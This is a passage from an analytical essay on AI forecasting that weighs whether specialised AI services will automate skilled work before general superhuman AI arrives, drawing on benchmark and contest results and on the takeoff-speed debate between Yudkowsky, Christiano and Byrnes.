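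The programmer connects this with sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. A teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo had logged millions of hours and was still working towards driving on motorways and in snow. Long projects make the problem worse. If developers train a model by letting it attempt a task and telling it whether it succeeded, each attempt supplies roughly one bit of information. That's tolerable for a task that takes a minute, but a month-long project supplies only about one bit a month.

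The usual reply is that a model can learn within its context window, the text available to it as it works. The programmer doubted this. He argued that if models could really pick up new ideas from a few examples in context, they should be able to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. By the end of 2026 they could, which is evidence against him on that point. He also objected that long contexts are expensive and that models can't sort and consolidate their memories as people do.

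Developers have found partial ways round this too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what happened when GPT-5.6 Sol could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol finished all six with the two settings on. Frieder's agents keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts to consult after the original context has gone. According to Faisal, the winners of ARC Prize's 2026 paper award gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search the record with code. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 97.5% when it could carry its reasoning forward. Much of the models' apparent inability to learn was evidently a memory problem, which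 engineers could fix without changing the weights.

This evidence comes from games that last hours, while an accountant accumulates experience over years. Good notes may be enough for that too, but nobody can infer it from ARC-AGI-3. Drexler also relied on pooling what different systems learn. The programmer doubts that developers could easily merge what an accounting system and a therapy system had each learned on the job, because training would have changed the two networks in different ways and each would have absorbed its clients' secrets.

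Some researchers are trying to improve sample efficiency directly. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, calls it the most important problem in AI. He trained a small network from scratch, on about a thousand puzzles and no other text or images, in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in the first ARC-AGI set but only 7% in the second. By December 2026, another model trained from scratch, with 76 million parameters, had scored 35.69% on the second set's public leaderboard. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the improvement suggests that today's networks can learn from far fewer examples than they usually get.

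Continual learning has different implications for the order of arrival than Chollet's and LeCun's candidates. Most jobs involve learning on the job, so if AI can't do this, both automation and general superhuman AI will come later, and solving the problem would bring both closer at the same time. Someone who thinks continual learning is the missing piece therefore has a reason to expect AGI later, but not much reason to expect a long gap between automation and AGI.

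### From "needs a breakthrough" to "comes later"

If one of these critics is right and general intelligence needs a new algorithm, services will come first only if they are ready before someone finds it. Shah acknowledged in his 2019 summary of Drexler's report that an AGI agent could arrive before comprehensive services if researchers found "the one true learning algorithm". A commenter replied that such an algorithm needn't produce an agent, because developers could put it inside each service. Shah mostly agreed, but predicted that someone would build an AGI agent anyway, since it would offer large economic benefits that services hadn't yet captured. Drexler's argument that an agent would have little to sell holds only if the services are already on the market.

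A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. Let h be the chance per year that researchers find the algorithm, and let T be the number of years until services can do most skilled jobs. If h stays constant, and if general superhuman AI follows the discovery at once, then

chance that services come first = exp(−hT)

If h is 2% and T is ten years, the chance that services come first is 82%. If h is 5% and T is 15 years, the chance falls to 47%, even though most people would still call a breakthrough unlikely in any given year.

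Ngo said "significantly" before, which is a stronger claim. If that means at least five years earlier, the breakthrough must not come for T + 5 years, and the two chances drop to 74% and 37%. But turning a new algorithm into a superhuman system would take time. If that took five years, the two adjustments would cancel out.

Nobody knows h, but we can estimate it very roughly. ARC Prize (2025) describes reasoning systems as an invention on a par with language models. If that is right, there have been two such inventions within about a decade, or one every five years. If one in four inventions of that size would be enough for general intelligence, h is about 5%. The one in four is a guess, and somebody who thinks current methods are nowhere near general intelligence would choose a much smaller fraction.

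The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Far more people and money go into AI research than in 2019, so h has probably risen, and it could rise much further if AI systems take over the research. If h starts at 2% and doubles every five years, the chance that services come first over 15 years is 50%, compared with 74% if h stays at 2%.

Correcting other omissions raises the chance that services come first. General intelligence may need several discoveries, each building on the last. If it needs two, each with a 5% yearly chance once researchers can start looking for it, the chance that services come first within 15 years rises from 47% to 83%. Uncertainty about h also raises the chance a little. If h is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the chance over 15 years is 54%, compared with 44% using the average of 5.5%. This is because a long wait is quite likely if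 h is low, which outweighs the high chance of an early discovery if h is high.

The formula also treats T as independent of the breakthrough, but recent history suggests it isn't. The reasoning methods that produced o3's jump on ARC-AGI also made AI much better at programming, one of the skilled jobs that services are supposed to take over. An algorithm that brings general intelligence nearer will usually improve services too, so even several discoveries might shorten the time between the two without changing their order.

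## The case that general systems overtake specialised ones

Ngo thought specialised services would probably come first, but he didn't expect them to stay ahead. Much of his *Comments on CAIS* explains why a collection of them would lose to a single general system once somebody could build one. If general systems overtake specialised ones while neither can yet do most skilled jobs, the AI that eventually replaces lawyers and programmers will be a general system, and general superhuman AI may follow soon after.

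### Why one system might beat many

Ngo's first objection was that many complex tasks don't split into separate parts. While writing about Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind. That impression came from conversations and reading, changed as he wrote, and drew on a lot of background knowledge. He couldn't see how CAIS would divide this work between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays.

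Ngo accepted that an AGI might have modules inside it, but he objected to requiring that people specify, or at least understand, what each module does and how the modules exchange information. He expected developers to get better results by determining both through training. On simpler tasks, end-to-end training, which adjusts a whole system at once according to its final output, was already beating systems that people had designed in stages. Drexler could avoid the objection by counting any useful computation as a service, but then each lobe of the human brain would also count as one.

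Ngo also pointed out that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. A lawyer and an engineer both read, remember, plan and notice contradictions. If many services need these abilities, it is probably more efficient to build them once, in one system. It would be more efficient still if that system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, because nobody would have to retrain it for each one. Ngo thought such a system would be AGI in the usual sense rather than a service.

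Drexler answered in his correspondence with Shah that a broad range of skills involves many different routes from input to output, so developers cannot train all of them "end to end" as if they were one task. He also argued that whatever mechanism joins skills inside a single agent should work equally well between services. Services could pass each other the numerical representations that networks use internally, and developers could jointly train services that often worked together. Shah replied that the more developers did this, the less the result would resemble the modular, easily inspected systems that Drexler wanted.

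One commenter proposed testing whether tasks overlap by connecting the inner layers of a network that plays the video game *Mario* to those of one that translates Greek, then seeing whether further training strengthens the connections. Large language models are a looser version of this experiment, since a single network learns translation, law and programming together. They provide some evidence that tasks involving text overlap a great deal, but little evidence about whether those tasks overlap with playing *Mario*.

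Shah predicted that modular systems would come first and integrated ones would gradually replace them. Two years later he said more precisely that, for any task, an integrated system does better above some threshold of data, computing power and model capacity, at least on cases like those it was trained on. Below that threshold, a modular system usually does better. Harder tasks have higher thresholds, so as these resources grow, integrated systems take over one task after another, while people use modular systems for tasks that no AI could do before. Shah expected this to continue until AI was slightly past human level.

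Shah's prediction is about how developers put a system together, not how many things it can do. A network that only predicts protein shapes can be thoroughly integrated and still be a specialist. The prediction that general systems will overtake specialists therefore also depends on Ngo's point about shared faculties, which may be true in some fields and false in others.

### The case for specialisation

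Four researchers, including Yann LeCun, argue the opposite in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say AI researchers should stop treating generality as the goal, and they don't think even people are general. Magnus Carlsen plays chess brilliantly by human standards, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him. We don't notice most of the things humans are bad at.

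Part of their case rests on a mathematical result, the "No Free Lunch" theorem. Roughly, no learning method does better than every other on all possible problems, so a method that does well on some must do worse on others. They add that a developer with limited resources can achieve more on one task than on many. Training on several tasks can also cause "negative transfer", where improving a network at one task makes it worse at another. Their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They doubt that an AI which also folded laundry could match it.

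The theorem is weak evidence about jobs because it covers all possible problems, including many with no pattern to learn, whereas law, medicine and accounting have a lot in common. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. They also point out that many large models send each input to specialised parts of the network, which they count as a win for specialisation. It may be, but customers would still be using one system, and it would still count as one under Ngo's definition of general superhuman AI.

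The argument from limited resources is stronger, especially when a company wants something cheap to run. It is also consistent with Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that make good use of more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues accept this lesson. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a good protein model, but still expect the best one to specialise in proteins.

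They propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could adapt to outperform people at anything they do and learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Such an AI might produce a new specialist whenever somebody needed one, much like Drexler's service for making services. But Ngo argued earlier that a system which learns new tasks that quickly is already AGI, so the two sides may be describing similar machines.

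### Go, proteins and translation

Specialised systems won easily in the early cases. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, without studying human games. DeepMind used the same fairly general learning algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, so each network was a specialist. The strongest Go programs still work in much the same way.

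AlphaFold 2 reached a comparable milestone in 2020 at CASP, a contest in which researchers predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and predictions that score above 90 are roughly as accurate as laboratory measurements. People can't do this task unaided, so the standard of comparison for AlphaFold was experimental equipment rather than experts' judgement.

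Specialised systems also led at first in translation. In 2018 researchers at Microsoft reported that a system trained only for translation had matched professionals on Chinese-to-English news. Other researchers soon found that judges who read whole documents instead of isolated sentences preferred the professionals' work. By 2024 general models were ahead. At that year's WMT, the main annual contest in machine translation, human judges put Anthropic's general model Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the top group for most language pairs. Ngo's argument about shared faculties would predict this, because translating a long document well requires some understanding of its subject.

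### Competitive programming

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) directly compares specialised and general systems in programming contests, where people write programs to solve hard puzzles and hidden tests check whether the programs work. OpenAI's general model o1 reasons at length before answering. OpenAI gave a copy of o1 more training on programming and built a procedure around it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary school students. This specialised system, o1-ioi, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups to choose up to 50 submissions.

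OpenAI's next general model, o3, did not use a procedure of this kind. OpenAI simply generated about 1,000 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. o3 learned some of the same techniques by itself during training, such as writing a slow but reliable program to check the answers of a faster one. The ratings below come from simulated contests on Codeforces, a competitive programming website.

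| System | Type | Rating | Percentile of human competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | general, without long reasoning | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | general | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | specialised | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | specialised | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3 | general | 2,724 | 99.8th |

At the IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, which was about average. When OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems with the same submission limit, it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

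OpenAI raised a model's rating by more than 500 points by specialising it. Because o3 was a newer model with much more training, these results don't show that specialisation doesn't help, though they are often read that way. They do show that the advantage was brief, since the contest was in September 2024 and OpenAI published o3's result the following February.

A later NVIDIA study includes specialists and general models from about the same time. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) used 22,000 contest problems to specialise two general models. With one attempt at each 2025 IOI problem, the smaller model improved from 21.7% to 48.5% of the available points, and the larger model from 45.5% to 50.7%. The specialised smaller model therefore scored slightly higher than the unspecialised larger one, which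 uses about 18 times as many parameters at each step. GLM-5.2, a general model from another company, scored 66.0% without any of this training.

For the 2026 IOI, Ficek and colleagues then trained a version of their larger model on solutions written by GLM-5.2. Its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems rose to 59.4%, still below GLM-5.2's. But in the live contest it could make 50 submissions per problem. In each of five rounds, it generated hundreds of candidate solutions, submitted ten, and used the scores to improve the next batch. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and used up to 760 powerful processors at once.

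In this case a specialised system beat the best human at the IOI before a general one did. But most of its advantage came from search and feedback, and somebody could use the same procedure with a stronger general model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA had done something similar a year earlier. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), they reached gold-medal level with OpenAI's general model gpt-oss-120b by generating many solutions and choosing carefully among them.

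In other contests, the first systems to beat the best people were general models. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the company used general-purpose reasoning models, trained none of them specifically for the contest, and let the system choose which answers to submit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

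The AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2026 were more one-sided. The contest has an algorithm division, where programs must find exact answers, and a heuristic division, where they look for the best answer they can find to an open-ended problem. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI won both, although the organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people. A year earlier, its models had come second in the heuristic division and hadn't been good enough to enter the algorithm division. This time OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points in the algorithm division, and the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, a general model, with "a small harness", software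 that let it use more computing during the contest.

### Mathematics

Something similar happened at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where secondary school students get nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, according to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Experts first had to translate the problems into formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved its problem in 19 seconds, but some of the others took up to three days.

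A year later, general models won gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's Gemini scored 35 points. It read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's experimental model got the same score. In a statement that Willison reproduced, Alexander Wei of OpenAI said the model did so without any "narrow, task-specific methodology".

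Google's model was less purely general, because Google had given it extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to consult, and some tips on approaching olympiad problems. The specialised systems of 2024 weren't purely specialised either, since AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model and Google DeepMind had used Gemini to translate about a million practice problems into Lean. Even so, between 2024 and 2025 most of the mathematical work moved into the general model.

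By 2026 a perfect score at the maths Olympiad no longer distinguished general systems from specialised ones. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that RedNote, a Chinese social media company, had the first AI to get full marks in the official marking. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and to a model from Axiom Math, a startup devoted to mathematics. He reported that all four scored the full 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Das's test was informal, and his firm has invested in Anthropic.

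Research mathematics is a better test than the olympiad because nobody knows the answers beforehand. Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI has released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to problems from across mathematics, but a system specialised in mathematics might also have that much breadth. Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. This is better evidence for general systems because Alpöge worked with Claude, a general model that people also use to write software and draft letters.

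Formal systems still have an advantage in checking. Nature Asia's *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025) notes that a language model's reasoning is difficult to verify when it is written in ordinary language. A small program can check a proof written in Lean, however strange the argument looks. But general models can also learn to write Lean, so this kind of checking doesn't require a specialised mathematical system.

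### Driving and breast screening

In driving, the strongest evidence still favours specialised systems. Waymo built its system for driving, with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Waymo researchers estimated that, over 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025, the company's cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain, and the result applies only to places where Waymo had chosen to operate.

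Waymo has also tried starting from a general model. In 2024 its researchers adapted Gemini into EMMA, an experimental system that plans a car's route from camera images and written instructions. It did well on several benchmarks, but the researchers said it could handle only a few images at a time, couldn't use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing power. These limitations were serious because a car has to react within a fraction of a second, but they were mostly engineering problems, and general models have become much faster since.

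In breast screening, the best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists working with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% when two radiologists read the images without it, and did not raise more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this could have been chance. The AI was a specialised system that scored each image for risk, and earlier results from the trial showed that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%. But radiologists still made the decisions, so the trial doesn't show how well the AI would do alone.

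### Where specialists still lead

General systems have caught up in translation, programming and mathematics, but specialised systems still have the best results in Go, protein structure, driving and breast screening. The obvious explanation is the training data. General models learn mostly from text, and people have written a great deal about the first three subjects, much of it explaining how to solve problems. The models' training data includes far less lidar or mammography.

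That can't be the whole explanation, because a Go position is easy to describe in text. Practice with reliable scoring doesn't separate the two groups either, since a computer can score a Go game, a program or a formal proof. A more likely reason for the specialists' lead in Go is that a good Go program examines thousands of positions before each move, and a small network can do this with much less computation than a large language model. General knowledge also helps less in Go than in translation, so a company that trained a general model to play Go would pay for a lot of ability it didn't need.

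Regulation and slow evidence matter more in medicine. The Swedish trial enrolled women in 2021 and 2022, and the researchers then had to wait to see which women developed cancer before their next screening. If researchers began the same trial today with a general model, they probably wouldn't have full results until about 2030. Regulators also approve medical software for a stated purpose, so a general model needs separate evidence for reading mammograms, however good it is at everything else. Specialised systems could therefore keep their lead in proven results for years after general models overtake them in ability.

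Counting fields makes the record of general systems look stronger than it is. They overtook specialised systems in both programming and mathematics within about a year. The reason was much the same in both fields, as developers had learned to train models to reason at length on problems whose answers a computer or an expert could check. It would be fairer to count this as one success than as two independent ones. Translation is a separate case, in which specialised systems kept their lead for about six years.

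Even so, the record counts against the mechanism that Ngo proposed in 2019, in which each profession gets an AI trained on its own data. Most cognitively difficult jobs consist largely of reading, writing, calculating and programming, and one general model now matches or beats purpose-built systems at these tasks. Specialised systems still lead in some areas that matter a great deal to patients and passengers, but these cover only a small part of skilled work. Contest results can't settle whether general models can do whole jobs, but if general models can't, there is little sign that specialised systems will do those jobs first.

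### Whether an adapted general model is a service

By Drexler's definition, a general model adapted to a bounded task is a specialised system, because the bounds apply to the task and not to how developers build the system. Google's olympiad version of Gemini qualifies. Sakana AI's *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* describes another example, an agent that used several companies' general models to beat 804 people at a computing cost of $1,300. Drexler accepted adapted general models as services in his 2023 retrospective.

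Almost any commercial use of a general model is a service, so Drexler could easily be right about the form AI takes. His view of the order of arrival gets less support. If developers build services mainly by adapting general models, whatever improves the services usually also brings general superhuman AI closer. In 2019 Drexler could point to translation software and Go programs that had little to do with building a general mind. An AI lawyer that improves because its underlying general model has improved is weaker evidence that services can advance separately from general AI.

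How much this matters depends on how much of the ability comes from the adaptation. AlphaFold would be useless without its training on proteins. NVIDIA's small programming model got more than half of its single-attempt score from specialisation, while the large one already had about nine-tenths of its first specialised score before it was specialised. As general models improve, the adaptation contributes less, and in some cases a few sentences of instructions are enough. Nobody then needs to build a new service for each job, which is why Ngo said that such a system would no longer be a service.

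A general model can be better than any specialist at contracts, code and proofs and yet be worse than the best people at many other cognitive tasks, so there could still be a long gap before AI is generally superhuman. Services would then come first, as cheaper or earlier uses of a system that was still becoming general. But general models have weakened Drexler's expectation that services would develop along a separate path.

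## The dispute over a sudden jump to generality

If general models keep improving by small steps, they may be able to do most skilled jobs for some years before they can do nearly everything. Some researchers instead expect AI to stay limited, with a fairly small effect on the economy, until one system crosses a threshold and soon afterwards outperforms people at almost any cognitive task. AI services would then have no time to take over most skilled work first.

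This dispute is part of a wider debate about "takeoff". Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, gives the classic definition of takeoff speed as the time from AGI to superintelligence, though she finds both terms slippery. The services-first claim covers a period that begins earlier, when AI can do most skilled jobs. But most of the arguments about takeoff also apply to the claim, because they concern how abruptly general ability appears.

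### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the 2000s that the jump to general AI would be abrupt. One of his main pieces of evidence is human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split some six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have much the same parts. Yet humans have developed technology that took them to the Moon, far beyond the stones chimpanzees use to crack nuts.

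Human abilities also emerged together. Natural selection never favoured anyone for being good at chemistry, contract law or orbital mechanics, because nobody did these things while the brain was evolving. Whatever helped our ancestors make tools and manage allies turned out to be enough for all of these fields, and no intermediate species could do one but not the others. If AI develops in the same way, companies will have systems that are poor at every profession and then a system that is good at all of them, rather than automating the professions one after another.

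The usual reply, which Paul Christiano and others make, is that humans' sudden gain was in abilities evolution hadn't selected for, such as doing science. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a review of such arguments by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, points out that evolution selected for short-term survival and social success, and it is unclear that humans were far ahead of earlier hominids by that standard. Had evolution selected for human-like achievements all along, it could probably have produced animals with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable. AI developers do work on these achievements, since customers pay for legal and scientific work, so we should expect to see the somewhat less capable versions first.

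AI Impacts also doubts that the whole difference lies in individual brains. Language let people share what they discovered, and a human who grew up without that shared knowledge wouldn't get to the Moon either. Language models are trained on the written record, so if much of the human jump came from accumulated knowledge, current models have already benefited from it.

These replies weaken the argument but don't refute it. Developers optimise for what they can measure, such as predicting text or passing tests, and general ability might still appear as a by-product, as the ability to do science did in human evolution. In the 2021 conversation described below, Yudkowsky said he expected a "sufficiently high level where things go whooosh humans-from-hominids style". He didn't say how anyone would recognise that level in advance, so the argument is hard to test before the jump happens.

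### Why incomplete systems might matter little

Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed these questions at length in writing in September 2021. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped invent the method of training models from human feedback that made modern chatbots possible. Yudkowsky told Christiano that he expected AI to have little effect on world output until AGI could bypass the ordinary economy.

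His first reason was that an almost complete technology can be worth very little. Someone who has 95% of what it takes to build a self-replicating artificial organism gets less than 10% of the impact. A car that handles 99% of road situations is "economically almost worthless". He thought GPT-3 had few applications for the same reason, while Christiano thought the main problem was that it was "still really dumb".

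Yudkowsky's other reasons were about the economy. World output depends on long chains of production, so even if one link improves enormously, the others still limit the total. Laws also get in the way. People could build a new city that allowed only driverless cars, where 99% would be good enough, but in practice nobody can build one. Yudkowsky thought it very plausible that in a world with open borders and much looser rules on housing and medicine, output would double before AGI had much effect, though maybe not within four years.

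Only the first reason conflicts with the services-first claim, which is about what AI can do rather than how far the economy has adopted it.

Events since 2021 have supported Yudkowsky's view of the economy more than his view of incomplete systems. Waymo sold rides without needing a new city, by choosing areas its cars could handle while they still couldn't handle others. Programmers pay for models that can't do their whole job. But the world economy is still growing by roughly 3% a year, much as it did before these products existed.

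### A new learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes the most detailed recent version of the argument for a jump. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) starts with a scenario commonly discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team builds a system that goes from "unimpressive" to superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. This sudden rise is nicknamed "foom". Byrnes thinks the scenario is still likely, even though large language models seemed to make it obsolete because they need enormous data centres and have improved publicly. He expects a different kind of AI to replace them.

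Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It seems to use broadly similar learning machinery throughout, and people have used it to learn to fly aircraft, found companies and do quantum mechanics, none of which evolution prepared them for. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple and very powerful way of learning that AI researchers have yet to discover. He doesn't think language models have it, because they get much of their ability by imitating what people have written, whereas people as a group worked out language, science and technology without anyone to copy.

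A rough calculation shows why such a system might need little computing power. A common estimate, which could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way, is that a computer would need about 10¹⁵ operations per second to match the brain. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. So

computing for 30 years of learning ≈ 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

That is about a twentieth of the computation that outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022. A thousand modern AI chips could do that much in a few weeks. But the estimate assumes that researchers already know the algorithm, and leaves out the failed experiments they would run while looking for it.

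Byrnes expects little warning because a machine that has to work things out for itself, as a baby does, is useless in its early versions. Even a mediocre imitator of human text is useful, so companies could sell early language models and improve them year by year. By the time a machine that learns from scratch can compete with existing AI at anything people care about, its designers have solved most of the hard problems. Byrnes guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, even if the system contributes nothing to its own design. A small company could do that much research in a year.

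One objection is that the genome may supply much more than a simple algorithm. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to adjust how brains develop and what they find rewarding, and engineers might have to rediscover many of those adjustments one at a time. That would produce a series of visible, partial successes. Small networks trained from scratch on ARC puzzles, which are about as far from imitating human text as current systems get, provide a little evidence of this. One solved 7% of the second puzzle set, and by December 2026 another had scored about 36%. Their progress is easy to follow, though solving puzzles is still very different from learning like a child.

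The first useful version of a better learning method might also come from existing AI laboratories, which could add it to their large language models. Even a rough early form might then be useful. Byrnes's prediction of little warning depends on the method being nearly useless until it can work on its own.

The earlier timing calculation allowed for the five years it might take to turn a new algorithm into general superhuman AI. Byrnes gives a reason to leave those years out. In the example with a 5% yearly chance of a breakthrough, leaving them out cuts the chance that services arrive at least five years ahead from 47% to 37%. On his view, services aren't a stage on the way to the algorithm, so they can still come first only if nobody has found it yet.

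### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano replies that when a technology would be very valuable, many people try to build it. Before any of them can build a very good version, somebody can usually build a slightly worse one that is also worth building. A single project can leap far ahead only if everyone else has overlooked that slightly worse version, which becomes less likely as more people look.

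In the 2021 conversation he described this as a difference between innovations and industries. An innovation can be a surprise because few people were working on it, but it usually starts out too weak to matter. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane needed years of improvement before it was important, and aviation became an industry in the meantime. AI Impacts makes a similar point about early aeroplanes. Some measurements do begin high, since the first aeroplanes were already about 40 feet wide, but they didn't fly far or fast. If a new machine could transform the economy on its first day, there should be a jump in something people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

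The atomic bomb was the closest thing to a counterexample that Christiano would accept. Yudkowsky remarked that someone with Christiano's view could surely draw a graph that made even nuclear weapons look like business as usual. Christiano then noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. He thought the bomb would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to significantly improve destruction per dollar.

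Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about Go. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's best program ended up about ten years ahead of the earlier trend, a large discontinuity, which he attributed to how little anyone had previously invested in Go. Yudkowsky suspected that people had chosen the measure of progress after the fact because it looked smooth, but Christiano said his graph dated from 2014. Later that autumn, they discussed EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. Yudkowsky said the result, if true, would be "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of modern AI, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same problem. A few weeks earlier, he had called another result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Neither man had said beforehand how large a jump would settle the dispute.

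Yudkowsky's better objection was that investors often fail to act early. Evergrande, a Chinese property company, was collapsing that month, and he had read about its troubles weeks before share prices fell sharply. Far more people can trade shares than can build advanced AI. If even stock investors react late, he argued, it is optimistic to assume that companies will find and exploit every weaker form of AGI in good time. Christiano replied that the market had drifted down 2.5% over two weeks and then lost another 1.5%.

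This objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2021. Companies have now invested so heavily in AI that they would probably notice a valuable, slightly worse version of the leading system, at least if it were a language model. An early version of Byrnes's algorithm could more easily be missed, because comparatively few people are looking for it.

### How fast a slow takeoff can be

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed an economic test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes without that earlier four-year doubling.

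Even the slow case would be unlike anything in history. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year:

2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19

Suppose output doubles in four years, then in two, then in one. This counts as a slow takeoff, but the world economy is eight times larger after seven years. At 3% growth, it would take about 70 years to grow that much. The definition also doesn't specify when takeoff starts, so someone who expects a slow takeoff can expect it to start next year.

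Christiano argued that AI would transform the world sooner in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, because it would do so before it was fully general. In a fast takeoff, life would stay fairly normal until shortly before the end. Yudkowsky's fast-takeoff forecast therefore implies less change in economic growth over the next few years, and little change in growth is no evidence that general superhuman AI is far off.

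The test combines the prediction that AI will improve without a large jump in ability with the prediction that people will use the intermediate systems on a huge scale. The first could be right and the second wrong. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't very worried about AI have come to expect AGI soon but think it will transform the physical world slowly. To make such disagreements clearer, she suggests asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, AI would bring to fields such as batteries and robotics in each calendar year.

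### What continuity implies about the order

The slightly worse version of general superhuman AI would itself be fairly general. It might match a typical professional at most things but fall short of the best people at many. Continuity therefore suggests that a system able to do most skilled jobs would exist before one that beats everyone at nearly everything, which is enough for the services-first claim if the gap between the two is long enough. But continuity does not support Drexler's expectation that narrow services would come first.

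But the length of the gap depends on the speed of progress. If the two systems are five years apart at today's pace and progress becomes ten times faster, they will be six months apart. The earlier system might also never be released. A developer whose model was improving every week could reasonably use its computers for research instead of selling the model to law firms, particularly if it feared theft or expected a much better version within months. AI that could replace most skilled workers would then exist for a few months without replacing many of them. Ngo would be right about the order of events but wrong to say "significantly".

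### Christiano in 2026

By 2026 Christiano expected something close to this. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that September, he warned of a rapid acceleration "very soon" (Christiano 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He thought full automation of AI research could take from several months to several years, after which better AI researchers would produce better AI, and so on. If that feedback were strong enough, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the whole period since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind language models. That would be about 18 times the earlier pace. A five-year gap would shrink to little more than three months if progress depended only on algorithms, but much of the earlier progress also came from building more computers.

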